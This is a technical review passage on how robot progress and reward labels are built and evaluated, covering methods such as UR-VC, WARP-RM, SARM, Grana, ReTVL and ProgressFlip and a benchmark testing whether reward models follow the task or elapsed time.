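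Zhao and colleagues tested UR-VC on recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments. With 150 episodes, 98% of frames had at least one match in another episode. In the matches they display, garments of different colours are at the same stage of folding, which suggests that the embedding reflects the cloth's shape more than its appearance. After correction, 13.4% of frames had a negative advantage, meaning the label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the episode, about 1.7 seconds.

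The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with normalized time, as expected, since no label can move far. Zhao and colleagues had no record of true progress to check against, so they could not tell how many of the drops in the labels were real setbacks. Enlarging the collection from 50 episodes to about 10,000 made the corrected labels roughly a third smoother, which suggests that they were less noisy but does not show that they were less biased.

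They then trained two robot policies on the same demonstrations, including 1,795 that showed recoveries from poor cloth states. For one policy, they marked the top 20% of frames by corrected advantage as positive. It succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, and the other policy in 131. Because the other policy had no advantage labels, the experiment does not measure how much better corrected labels are than raw time labels, or even than marking a random 20% of frames as positive.

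The difference of 11 successes is also about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily account for it. Eight of the 11 came from trials on one of the six table surfaces, a light-yellow cloth. Since Zhao and colleagues trained one policy per method, some of the difference may reflect variation between training runs.

### Predicting relative speed

Yu and colleagues' model, WARP-RM, estimates how fast the task is advancing at each moment instead of using a common scale from 0 to 1. As a result, a pause early in an episode no longer shifts the label of every later frame.

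A program makes each training example by picking 32 frames from a demonstration, as though playing the video at a changing speed. The speed varies smoothly, mostly between half and double its average, and the playback sometimes reverses. Each frame's label is its signed time offset from the first frame of the clip, divided by 46.5 seconds, the length of a clip at normal speed. A frame 23.25 seconds later in the recording gets +0.5, and one 9.3 seconds earlier gets −0.2. The model receives the images but not the playback speed, so it must estimate from the images how much of the task lies between them.

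To score a new episode, Yu and colleagues show the model clips with frames 1.5 seconds apart. The differences between successive predictions give a speed for each moment. They move the clip along one frame at a time and average the speeds that cover the same frame. A result of 1 means the task is advancing at the average pace of the training demonstrations, 0 means it has stalled, and a negative number means the robot is undoing its work.

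Slow playback teaches the model that very similar images should have nearly the same label. A real pause in a training video would contradict this, because the recorded time keeps advancing at the normal rate while nothing changes. Yu and colleagues therefore train WARP-RM only on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, which are all under a minute long and should contain few pauses.

A method called WARP-BC (BC stands for behaviour cloning, or plain imitation) uses the scores to select and weight training data. It keeps only one-second stretches of demonstration that end with a speed above 1, and gives the faster ones more weight. With demonstrations of up to 60, 90 and 120 seconds, WARP-BC folded 20, 19 and 14 shirts out of 20, while plain imitation folded 20, 2 and 0. With the 90-second limit, WARP-BC kept 34.4% of the data. The slower demonstrations evidently contained plenty of good work.

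Yu and colleagues also compared WARP-BC with SARM, SCIZOR and DemInf, which select data in other ways. SARM is a reward model that learns from stages that people have marked. SCIZOR, like TimeRewarder, predicts the time between two frames. DemInf selects whole episodes with a statistical measure and does not estimate progress. The shirt comparison used the 90-second collection plus 867 annotated episodes that SARM needs. In a second comparison, a simulated robot put six bottles into a bin in each of 512 scenes.

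| Selection method | Shirts folded | Shirt data kept | Bottles placed per scene, with 31.5% of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP-BC | 20/20 | 33.7% | 4.53 |
| DemInf | 18/20 | 33.7% | 4.33 |
| SCIZOR | 2/20 | 66.7% | 4.30 |
| SARM | 2/20 | 66.6% | 4.19 |
| ReWiND | – | – | 3.78 |
| Random choice | – | – | 3.77 |

WARP-BC beat SARM by a wide margin in the shirt results, but SARM kept about twice as much data, which alone could explain much of the gap. When Yu and colleagues relaxed their own threshold on the 90-second collection so that 97% of the data remained, WARP-BC fell from 19 successes to 3. In simulation, where every selection method kept the same share of the data, WARP-BC led SARM by only 0.34 bottles per scene (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.51), although SARM had the advantage of exact stage boundaries from the simulator.

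Careful selection still matters. A policy trained on all the bottle data placed 3.89 bottles per scene, slightly more than one trained on a random 31.5% of it. Selecting data by ReWiND's normalized-time scores did no better than random choice on this task. DemInf's two-shirt shortfall could be due to chance, but its policy was slower, folding 25 shirts an hour against 45 for WARP-BC.

This study also uses elapsed time as a measure of quality. Yu and colleagues treat longer demonstrations as worse, train WARP-RM on the shortest demonstrations, and keep only work that is faster than the reference pace. They call episode length a coarse proxy. The results show that WARP-BC can remove hesitation and repeated attempts from slow recordings of shirt folding, but not how it would handle a demonstration that is slow because the operator is being careful.

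A separate, more direct test of progress used mistakes that annotators had previously marked in 452 shirt-folding episodes. In 23 of 24 cases, WARP-RM's predicted speed was lower during a mistake than during productive work of equal length in the same episode. Given one random frame from each, the model would score the productive frame higher 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the speed of the robot's arms and 68% for the change in the garment's visible area. So the model's predictions reflect more than how quickly things are moving, at least on this task and in this small sample.

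### Predicting time remaining

A label that measures the time remaining until completion isn't affected by earlier delays, but it still includes any that come later. RynnValue predicts this time in seconds, up to a little over ten minutes, and the signed offset between successive frames. Because the time remaining depends on the robot's speed, Huang and colleagues also tell the model which type of robot the frames show. RynnValue had a ranking score of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for Robometer, a reward model that learns from both normalized progress and comparisons between attempts. A version of Robometer without the comparisons scored 0.292.

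Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that time remaining is a better label than normalized progress. But the choice of label cannot account for the whole gap, because the two models differ in many other ways, and RynnValue without shuffling scored 0.159, lower than the progress-only Robometer.

They also used RynnValue to train policies for four real-world tasks that were not in its training data: putting bread in a basket, serving a steak with a spatula, placing a box in a drawer, and moving a box with two arms. At each step, the robot's reward was the change in predicted closeness to completion, minus a fixed time penalty. Trained on recorded attempts, the policies succeeded in 82.5% of trials on average, compared with 63.8% for policies trained with Robometer's scores and 22.5% for those rewarded only for success. With 20 trials per task, the advantage over Robometer is about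 15 successes out of 80.

Amin and colleagues call their training method RECAP, and comparisons of progress estimators also use that name for the method's value function, described earlier. Amin and colleagues mark actions with a high predicted advantage as positive. They also mark every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, because they assume that experts correct well.

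With this method, the robot more than doubled its hourly output on espresso making and varied laundry, and its failure rate on these tasks fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, shared among four robots, without any human corrections.

The baseline for these figures is the same model before it had practised on the task, so the gains reflect additional robot data as well as the value function. Amin and colleagues also compared three ways of using the value function to train a policy, and RECAP's worked much better than the other two. Their results show that time remaining is good enough to train a capable robot. They did not try another progress estimator in place of the value function, so it is unknown whether a state-based label would do better.

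### The judgment that people still make

None of these methods needs a person to grade individual steps, but all depend on someone knowing which attempts succeeded. UR-VC and WARP-RM start from demonstrations that people have already judged successful. During practice, TimeRewarder and ReWiND add a success bonus to the predicted reward. In the ReWiND experiments, a human supervisor provided the success signal, since someone had to reset the scene anyway. Huang and colleagues had operators record success or failure because the reward model's predictions may be noisy.

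An experiment by Amin and colleagues shows why this judgment is hard to avoid. They required a T-shirt to be folded with its collar facing up, and started the robot from a position in which it often folded the shirt with the collar down. A shirt folded the wrong way can take just as long and look just as finished, so timestamps alone would label it complete. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with a success label for each but no additional demonstrations or corrections, the robot got the fold right 97% of the time. People had to judge about 1,200 finished attempts, which is far less work than judging every second of them.

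### Where the repaired labels fail

States that look alike, such as the repeated picks mentioned in the robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues, remain a problem for every method that relies on images. UR-VC's time band separates such frames only if they are far apart in the episode. If a robot packs eight cubes at a steady pace, successive picks are 0.125 apart in normalized time, so the band includes the two picks before and the two after. If the cameras could not see into the box, the algorithm would average labels from different stages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cannot correct systematic matching errors.

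Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to remove low-quality stretches from the demonstrations for all four tasks, then trained one policy on the rest. Average success rose from 35.0% to 42.5%. Success on the bread task rose from 30% to 70%, but success on the box-and-drawer task fell from 40% to zero. RynnValue's cameras viewed the scene from outside, where a loose grip may look identical to a firm one, and a slightly misaligned box may look identical to one lined up with the drawer. Huang and colleagues think the filter probably discarded useful stretches for this reason.

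Necessary waiting causes a different error. Successive images barely change while an espresso machine fills a cup, just as they barely change during a pointless pause. A filter like WARP-BC's, which keeps only faster-than-average work, could delete the wait, and a policy trained on the remaining data might remove the cup too soon. If all the frames of a wait look the same, UR-VC's averaging gives them similar labels. The label then jumps when the wait ends, so whatever the robot does at that moment gets credit for the whole wait.

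Time remaining falls during a wait, but it favours speed in general. Huang and colleagues say their labels are based on the assumption that the aim is roughly to finish as soon as possible, and suggest adding penalties related to energy, safety and precision. Without such penalties, a robot that carries a full cup slowly to avoid spilling it appears further from completion than one that rushes.

Successful recordings contain no irreversible mistakes, such as spilling the coffee when the robot cannot make another. UR-VC would probably find no match for the spill and keep the original time labels, which would continue to rise afterward. RECAP's value function can learn to give the spill a low score because its training data include failed attempts.

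Reversed video cannot fill this gap, since a reversed pour shows coffee flowing up out of the cup. Even for reversible mistakes, it may not look like a real failure. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls in a fraction of a second and may roll away. In a reversed recording of a pick, the hand gently lowers the cup to the exact spot it came from. TimeRewarder largely avoids the problem because it takes two still images as input, which show no impossible motion in either order. ReWiND and WARP-RM take sequences of frames, so they also learn from the reversed motion.

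In *ReWiND*, Zhang and colleagues admit that some rewound videos are physically implausible, but argue that these should do no harm because the model will never encounter such scenes in use. This addresses the concern about false examples, but it isn't evidence that the model will recognize the failures that do happen. The survey adds that implausible synthetic failures can leave artefacts for a model to exploit. Yu and colleagues found that reversed video resembles real setbacks closely enough to be useful for folding shirts. They say that this depends on the task, and advise others to check the resemblance on their own tasks before relying on the scores.

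## What do stages, retries and human takeovers add to robot progress labels?

Besides timestamps, a robot recording contains events that people or software can mark, such as the end of a stage, the start of an operator's correction, or a person taking control from the policy. Each event gives some information about the state of the task that elapsed time does not. Marking events takes much less work than grading every second, but most methods that use them still use elapsed time to label progress between events.

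### Fixing the scale at stage boundaries

A fully flattened shirt can have a normalized time anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, according to Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*. To give it a single label, they had people watch each demonstration and mark where every stage starts and ends. A program then turns the marks into labels:

1. It divides the length of each stage by the length of the demonstration.
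2. It averages these shares over all demonstrations. The average for stage k is the stage's weight, ᾱ_k.
3. Within a stage, the label rises in a straight line from the sum of the earlier weights to that sum plus ᾱ_k.

A frame in stage k therefore has the label

y = P_{k−1} + ᾱ_k τ

where P_{k−1} is the sum of the earlier weights and τ is normalized time within the stage. The table applies the weights from 500 shirt-folding demonstrations to an invented demonstration of 100 seconds, in which the operator is slow to flatten the shirt.

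| Stage | Weight | Seconds spent | t/T at the end | SARM label at the end | SARM credit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Move it to the centre | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Flatten it | 0.25 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.004 |
| Fold it | 0.55 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.022 |
| Put it in the corner | 0.10 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The flat shirt now has the label 0.35 in every demonstration, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, though, credit still depends only on time, so every second of flattening gets the same amount, including any in which the wrinkles come back. The credit over H steps is now ᾱ_k H/L instead of H/T, where L is the length of the stage in that demonstration.

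The weights also measure time. Folding counts for 55% of the task because operators spent an average of 55% of their time on it. If most operators get stuck at the same point, the stage containing that point gains weight, and averaging cannot remove this bias.

SARM uses one network to identify the current stage and another to estimate how much of that stage is done. Chen and colleagues excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes from its training data, so they used ReWiND's rewound videos as examples of lost progress. They tested SARM on 36 robot attempts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. Its progress scores put 35 attempts in the right group, compared with 30 when they trained it without rewound videos and 27 for ReWiND. In one failure, the robot almost folded the shirt, then crumpled it again and put it in the corner. ReWiND gave this ending a high score,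 but SARM did not.

Chen and colleagues also used the scores to train policies on 200 hours of demonstrations. An action gets full weight if predicted progress rises by more than 0.01 over the next 25 frames, no weight if it falls, and usually a partial weight in between. The threshold for full weight corresponds to a speed at which a robot would finish in about 90 seconds, and only the fastest 5% of demonstrations were that quick.

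| Training data | Folded from flat | Folded from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes (20 hours) | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

SARM's gain over equal weights is far too large to be chance. Its lead over ReWiND is less certain, because a five-shirt gap in 12 trials would occur by chance about one time in ten. Selecting short demonstrations helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones, where the robot also has to judge when the shirt is flat enough to fold. SARM's selection worked poorly in the earlier WARP-RM comparison, although it kept far more of the data there.

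### Keeping credit for finished stages

SARM's stage labels cannot represent a failure and recovery within a stage. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds this information. Its annotators mark the end of each subtask and two kinds of poor execution within it. Execution is "suboptimal" if the robot performs badly but loses no progress, for example when it holds a screw at the wrong angle. It is "regressed" if the robot loses progress, for example by dropping the screw. All other execution counts as normal.

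Each of the K subtasks is worth an equal share of the task, so the whole-task label is

P = (k + p)/K

where k is the number of completed subtasks and p is progress on the current one. During an attempt at a subtask, p rises with time, 20 times faster in normal stretches than in suboptimal ones. When execution regresses, p drops to zero and stays there until the robot starts to recover. Credit for completed subtasks remains.

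Cao and colleagues work through a recording of a robot assembling a model aeroplane. Six of the nine subtasks are complete, and the seventh is to insert a screw. After 8.3 seconds the screw slips. The robot then picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back, and reaches for the screw again. The whole-task label stays at 6/9 for these 19 seconds, although the robot never stops moving. The robot then grasps the screw and inserts it at 37.2 seconds, which brings the label to 7/9. If the label had risen linearly with time through this subtask, p would have gone from 22% to 73% while the screw was out of the robot's hand.

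Elapsed time still determines how much progress the failed attempt had made. Cao and colleagues had measured that a good attempt takes at least 9 seconds to reach 95% of the subtask, which was about the latest point at which they had seen the screw fall. They therefore calculate the value of p just before the slip as

0.95 × 8.33/9 = 0.88

An attempt that failed after 4.5 seconds would have reached 0.475. If a slower operator took 9 seconds to get to the same point in the insertion and dropped the screw there, that attempt would reach the full 0.95.

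The flat stretch also hides some differences between actions. Reaching for the drill was a mistake and putting it back was useful, but both receive zero credit. The credit for completed subtasks is correct only if they stay completed. If the falling screw knocked a wing loose, the label would still be 6/9.

In a study with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, this kind of annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress scores directly. Reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations without revision, compared with 76% of the direct scores. Acceptance means that an annotation followed the protocol, but its progress values could still be wrong. Marking only subtask boundaries took 1.1 minutes but misses failures within a subtask. At 1.5 minutes per minute of video, annotating the 7,000 hours of recordings behind RynnValue would take more than 10,000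 hours.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Cao and colleagues trained Robometer with its original labels and then with their own. They compared frames from different episodes that showed good and poor execution of the same subtask. With the original labels, the model scored the good frame higher 64% of the time for the aeroplane and 76% for a model car. With the new labels, these figures rose to 84% and 87%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 12 frames of poor execution per task.

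They also measured how often the score fell after a failure and rose again on recovery. With the new labels, this happened in 70% of failures on the aeroplane and 85% on the car, compared with 60% and 49% without them. By their formula, random scores would do this about 60% of the time, so only the result for the car is well above chance.

Knowing the current subtask is useful in itself. In another experiment, a robot assembled a toy tractor while a small version of Grana checked for stalled progress and for jumps to a later subtask, such as reaching for the drill before mounting a wheel. When Grana detected either, the robot paused, predicted the outcomes of several possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted progress. The robot completed 9 of 10 tractors with this planning and 2 of 10 without it. Cao and colleagues did not test planning with another progress estimator,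 so some of the gain may come from planning itself.

### Marking a setback without measuring it

Annotators often disagree about when a mistake began and when the robot had fully recovered. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask them to mark only the moment when a correction starts. This method, ReTVL, assumes that value falls before that moment and rises after it. (Its "value" is estimated progress, not expected return.)

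In training, the model compares pairs of moments around the mark. A moment shortly before or after the correction starts should score higher than one at the mark itself, and scores should be higher further from the mark on either side. For each pair, the loss is

−w log σ((V⁺ − V⁻)/c)

where V⁺ is the predicted value of the moment that should score higher, V⁻ is the other value, and c is a constant. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the model ranks the pair correctly. The weight w shrinks with distance from the mark, where it is less clear whether a frame belongs to the mistake.

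With ReTVL, nobody has to decide how far value falls. In an alternative version, Qin and colleagues trained the model to reproduce normalized time with artificial dips around each mark. This version scored the moments before a mistake above the retry in 49% of comparisons, whereas ReTVL did so in 74%. Robometer did so in only 9%, even though it ordered the frames of clean episodes almost perfectly, with a value-order correlation of 0.994, the highest of the four models compared.

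Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 annotated episodes for each of four tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a drawer. They then used it to weight a larger set of demonstrations. The resulting policies succeeded in 64 of 80 trials, compared with 50 with their own implementation of RECAP's value function and 33 when all actions had equal weight. The lead over RECAP's value function is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. ReTVL gave known bad actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for RECAP's value function.

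Outside the windows around each mark, ReTVL's labels are still t/T, so a retry affects the labels of everything that follows it. ReTVL also assumes that value rebounds after a correction, so if the correction also fails, the training pairs still teach the model that things are improving. Qin and colleagues list unsuccessful corrections and exploratory retries among the cases their method may not cover.

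These comparisons cannot easily replace time labels, because they determine which of two moments should score higher but do little to fix the scale. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) annotated stalls, setbacks and recoveries in robot recordings, and trained models with time labels, with comparisons based on the events, or with both. With comparisons alone, the model's scores had an average range of only 0.002 within an episode, too little to make a useful reward. The average range was 0.59 with time labels alone and 0.51 with both.

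The combination worked best as a reward. On four simulated tasks, the policy's success rate, averaged over practice, was 36.7%, compared with 19.6% for time labels alone. But the combined model matched the annotated relation in only 54% of setbacks from which the robot never recovered, up from 42% with time labels alone.

### Human takeovers as free labels

When a person supervises a robot and takes over before it fails, the control system records the moment automatically. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this moment as the point where progress changes from negative to positive, because the policy was failing before the takeover and the person was repairing the situation afterwards.

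ProgressFlip takes two observations from an episode and predicts the signed offset between them, divided by a maximum offset. The result, Δ, lies between −1 and 1. For pairs from expert demonstrations and from human recoveries, the label is the actual signed offset, as in TimeRewarder. For pairs from the failing stretch before a takeover, the loss is

max(0, Δ + m)

with a margin m of 0.1. A prediction of +0.2 for such a pair has a loss of 0.3, while predictions of −0.1 and −0.8 both have a loss of zero. The model must learn that the robot was not making progress, but it does not have to match any particular amount of lost progress.

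The label omits the amount of change because a takeover doesn't reveal it. Before a person steps in, the robot may have been standing still, wandering off course or undoing its work. If the label were the negative of the elapsed time, the model would have to give different answers to nearly identical inputs. When the robot is stuck in front of a glass, for example, two frames 10 steps apart look the same as two frames 40 steps apart, but their labels would be −10 and −40. With the one-sided loss, any answer of −0.1 or below is correct for both pairs. The model therefore learns to score stalls at −0.1 or below, which is a small error because their true change is zero.

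Gu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on two long tasks. A robot had to clear plates, a bowl and rubbish from a table in one and mix a whiskey sour in the other. They measured failure detection on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Version | Clearing a table | Mixing a whiskey sour |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Exact negative offsets for failures | 60.1 | 77.9 |
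| Comparison frames may lie beyond the takeover | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| No division into stages | training failed | 61.4 |

Exact offsets did great damage on the table task but little on the drink task. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to contradictory labels, but that does not explain why it was so much worse on one task than the other.

The third version shows that credit can be assigned wrongly even when the model is correct. ProgressFlip scores a frame by comparing it with the frame 32 steps later, about 1.6 seconds on the real robot. If a person takes over in between, the later frame shows their repair, and the policy's mistake gets credit for it. On the whiskey sour task, the mean score just before a takeover was −0.16 when Gu and colleagues stopped the comparison at the takeover, and +0.15 when they let it continue past that point.

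Stages limit how much of an episode counts as failure. A robot may have worked well for two minutes before it fumbled with a glass, so only the part of the current stage before the human takeover gets the failure label. That part can still include good work, such as a correct reach before a missed grasp. This mislabeling probably does limited harm, because the expert demonstrations contain similar reaches with positive labels and failure pairs make up only 1.0 to 1.5% of each training batch.

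Takeovers are less informative when failure is irreversible. In a simulated pouring task, operators had to step in before the robot spilled anything, so the recordings contained few clear failures. The policy trained with ProgressFlip succeeded in 52% of trials on this task, the same as with STEAM, the strongest competing model. On the other three simulated tasks, ProgressFlip outperformed STEAM by 6 to 12 percentage points. STEAM also learns signed offsets, but it uses only expert demonstrations, with reversed pairs to represent setbacks. A cautious operator could also leave few clear failures in the recordings of any task by taking over while the robot is still doing well.

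### Using takeovers to find the difficult stages

On the real table task, policies trained with ProgressFlip succeeded in 27 of 30 trials (90.0%), compared with 19 of 30 (63.3%) for STEAM. On the real drink task, they succeeded in 23 of 30 trials (76.7%), compared with 18 of 30 (60.0%) for STEAM. The difference on the table task is probably not due to chance, but the difference on the drink task could be.

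These policies also used takeovers in a second way. Gu and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a stage as

(number of episodes with a failure in the stage + 1)/(number of episodes that reached it + 2)

In ordinary imitation, a stage influences the policy in proportion to how long it lasts, so a brief but hard grasp has little influence. Gu and colleagues multiply a weight based on progress by one based on difficulty. If 40 episodes reach the ice-scooping stage and a person has to take over in 20 of them, the stage's difficulty is 21/42, or 0.5. About half of the training weight still follows duration, and the rest favours stages that are both difficult and long.

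| Training method | Clearing a table | Mixing a whiskey sour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 6.7% | 0% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers, equal weights | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| ProgressFlip scores, no difficulty weights | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| STEAM scores with difficulty weights | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| ProgressFlip scores with difficulty weights | 90.0% | 76.7% |

On the drink task, the difficulty weights mattered more than the choice of progress estimator. ProgressFlip's scores alone did no better than equal weights. One likely reason is that the weight, e^Δ, changes slowly with the score. Normal work on this task should score about +0.25, which gives a weight of 1.28, while a failing moment that scores −0.16 gets 0.85, so the policy still learned a good deal from the failures. SARM's weighting rule gives zero weight to negative progress. With that rule and no difficulty weights, the same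 scores produced 46.7% success on the drink task and 66.7% on the table task.

### Who decides what the stages are

Stage boundaries depend on someone's judgment. Annotators divided shirt folding into five stages in one of SARM's datasets and eight in another, mostly by splitting the fold into smaller steps. When stages are weighted by average duration, this hardly affects the scale, and a flat shirt is labeled 0.35 in both datasets. If every stage had an equal share, as in Grana, the same shirt would be labeled 3/5, or 0.6, with the first list and 2/8, or 0.25, with the second. Time-based weights have the advantage that splitting a stage in two does not make it count for more.

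Software can place the stage boundaries, but it must often rely on indirect signs. For the simulated pouring task, a script written by an AI agent ends the alignment stage when the robot's wrist reaches 60% of its maximum angle, and ends the pouring stage when the wrist has turned partway back. Neither rule checks whether any liquid reached the cup. For the whiskey sour, the scripts divided all 100 demonstrations automatically, but people had to check 6 of the 40 episodes with takeovers.

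Labeling setbacks also requires judgment. A missed grasp, for example, counts as a setback only if the robot already had hold of the object. Nie and colleagues had a general-purpose AI model and human annotators independently classify the main event in 8,146 recordings, and the model agreed with the annotators on 87.56% of them.

A more serious error is to list the wrong stages. Cao and colleagues write that Grana measures completion relative to the procedure the user specifies. If a user forgets to list tightening the screws, the score can rise smoothly to 100% while the wing is still loose, with no sign of the omission. SARM has a related problem because Chen and colleagues discarded every demonstration that did not contain the complete prescribed sequence, so the model had no examples of people completing the task another way.

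### When the image does not show the stage

Even with a correct list, a model has to recognize which stage is under way. Grana's training limits the error from a wrong choice. Suppose screw insertion, the seventh of nine subtasks, is half done, so the true progress is 6.5/9. If the model selects the eighth subtask, it should report zero progress on it, giving 7/9. If it selects the sixth, it should report that subtask as complete, giving 6/9. Either way, the error is half a subtask. Choosing a subtask much further away leads to a larger error.

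Cao and colleagues tested this on the model car, which has ten subtasks. Without training on the car, Grana chose the right subtask 69% of the time, with a typical error of 1.38 subtasks. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the subtask instead, with 87% accuracy, and Grana still estimated progress within it, the error fell to 0.49. Most of the original error therefore came from choosing the wrong subtask. But using GPT-6 for both steps cost about $38 per episode and took 42 seconds per estimate, while Grana alone took 0.16 seconds.

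Some images fit several stages equally well, such as those of the repeated button presses discussed earlier. In the *ProgressCompass* tests, Zhang and colleagues found that one model gave nearly the same score after each of eight presses. Giving the five models the current subtask cut their errors by 77 to 82%.

Much of this improvement comes from the information the models were given. The episodes have an average of 4.6 subtasks, so each subtask covers about 22 points on the 100-point scale. If progress within a subtask is even, always guessing its midpoint would give an average error of about 5.4 points. The five models had errors of 3.4 to 6.7 points, so most of them added only a little to that information. When the models were given the current subtask but started from their own estimate of where the previous one ended, the improvement was smaller, at 7% to 70%.

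Zhang and colleagues also built a system that identifies the subtask automatically. A general-purpose model describes the current step and how the scene should look once it is complete. Robometer scores progress on that step, and a second general-purpose model checks whether the expected result has appeared before the system moves on. With this system, Robometer's average error fell from 25.4 points to 9.3, compared with 4.9 when people supplied the correct subtask. When the checking model did not receive the description of the expected result, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes stuck on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40.

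## Do trained robot reward models follow the task or the clock?

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's scores follow the time order of the frames. A model that scores each frame only by the fraction of the episode elapsed (t/T) therefore gets a VOC of 1 on every episode, whatever happened in it.

A model that tracks the task can score lower on VOC than one that tracks time. In the invented episode B, the slip and the stall lower the correlation between true progress and time at the even steps to 0.82, so a clock scores higher than a perfect progress estimator. On a smooth episode such as A, the two would tie.

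To tell whether a reward model follows the task or only elapsed time, researchers therefore need recordings in which robots lose progress, and labels that fall when that happens.

### Recordings in which progress can be lost

Liang and colleagues published such a collection, RRM-Bench-1K, with their survey in November 2026. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. Many of the videos repeat an episode from another camera or with a narrower instruction, and the published counts imply fewer than 220 separate episodes.

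Annotators divide each episode's task into units, such as one object in its proper place, and mark when the robot completes a unit, fails at it or undoes it. A program converts the marks into a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a completed unit comes undone. In one episode, a robot putting books away sweeps the shelf and a shelved book off the table at 19.6 seconds, and the score drops to zero. A second score, which keeps credit for completed actions, ends at 0.25.

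Four suites of videos separate real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

- The Action–Effect suite has motion without its result. In one episode, a robot goes through the movements of watering a plant but does not water it. Of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, six kept or raised their scores.
- The Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite has the wrong object, place or order. When a robot put a product in the wrong basket, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion.
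- The Persistence/Reversal suite has achievements that last and achievements that the robot later loses. When the bookshelf fell, five of nine models dropped almost to zero, but two ended higher than before.
- The Visibility suite has camera views that hide the result. When a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from a wrist camera that faced the front of the drawer.

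### Why "always rising" is hard to beat

The main test measures whether the model's score rises or falls between frames one second apart. It covers the 17,381 transitions in which the label changes. The label falls in only 1,702 of these (9.8%), because even clumsy attempts mostly move forward, with brief setbacks.

A predictor that answers "rising" every time is therefore right 90.2% of the time. None of the 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested was as accurate, and the best reached 86.5%. (Nineteen of them are robot reward models and eight are more general models.) Accuracy is a poor guide here, so a better measure is falling F1:

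F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision, the share of predicted falls that are real, and R is recall, the share of real falls that the model predicts. "Always rising" has an F1 of zero for falls and 0.949 for rises, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.474. Nine of the 18 robot reward models tested with a single camera have a lower macro-F1.

Another baseline is to answer "falling" every time, which would give a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1, and a falling F1 of 0.18. Five of the 18 robot reward models have a lower F1.

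The table shows results for single-camera videos. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well a model's final scores rank different attempts at the same task (1 is a perfect ranking). The general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received all the frames of a video at once.

| Model | VOC | Falling F1 | Ranking of attempts (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock baseline | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
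| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.154 | 0.285 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.235 | 0.419 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest falling F1, 0.366. About 74% of the falls it predicted were real, but it predicted only 24% of the falls that happened. RoboReward-4B, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, has a VOC of 0.807 and the lowest falling F1, 0.072.

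VOC still carries some information about falling F1. In about two-thirds of pairs of the 18 robot reward models, the model with the higher VOC also has the higher falling F1. But this relation is too weak for choosing a model that has to detect setbacks.

### Different ways of missing a setback

A model can have a low falling F1 without following the clock. RoboReward's five grades are so coarse that its output stayed the same on 73% of transitions, and the test counts no change as a miss. The scores of most of the other robot reward models fluctuate too much instead. The median model predicted a fall on 25% of the transitions in which the task was advancing, whereas a score based only on elapsed time would never fall.

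General-purpose models that receive the whole video behave more like a clock. They lowered the score on only 1.9% to 3.9% of transitions, although they often left it unchanged.

Liang and colleagues also compared each model's scores with both elapsed time and the task-state label on the 131 episodes that include a setback or end with the task incomplete. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more strongly with time than with the label on most of these episodes. This was true of 75% of the episodes for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

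The differences were small, however, with a median gap between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Time and task state still rise together through much of an imperfect episode, so a model can correlate well with both. The result is evidence that most models track elapsed time slightly more closely than task state, but it does not show that they ignore the task.

Some of the misplaced credit goes to activity rather than elapsed time. On 922 transitions where the robot completed an action that did not advance the task, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted a rise in progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often than on transitions where neither label changed. General-purpose models also detected falls in progress far better after a dropped object than after a placement in the wrong location, which can look like progress unless the viewer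 checks the instruction.

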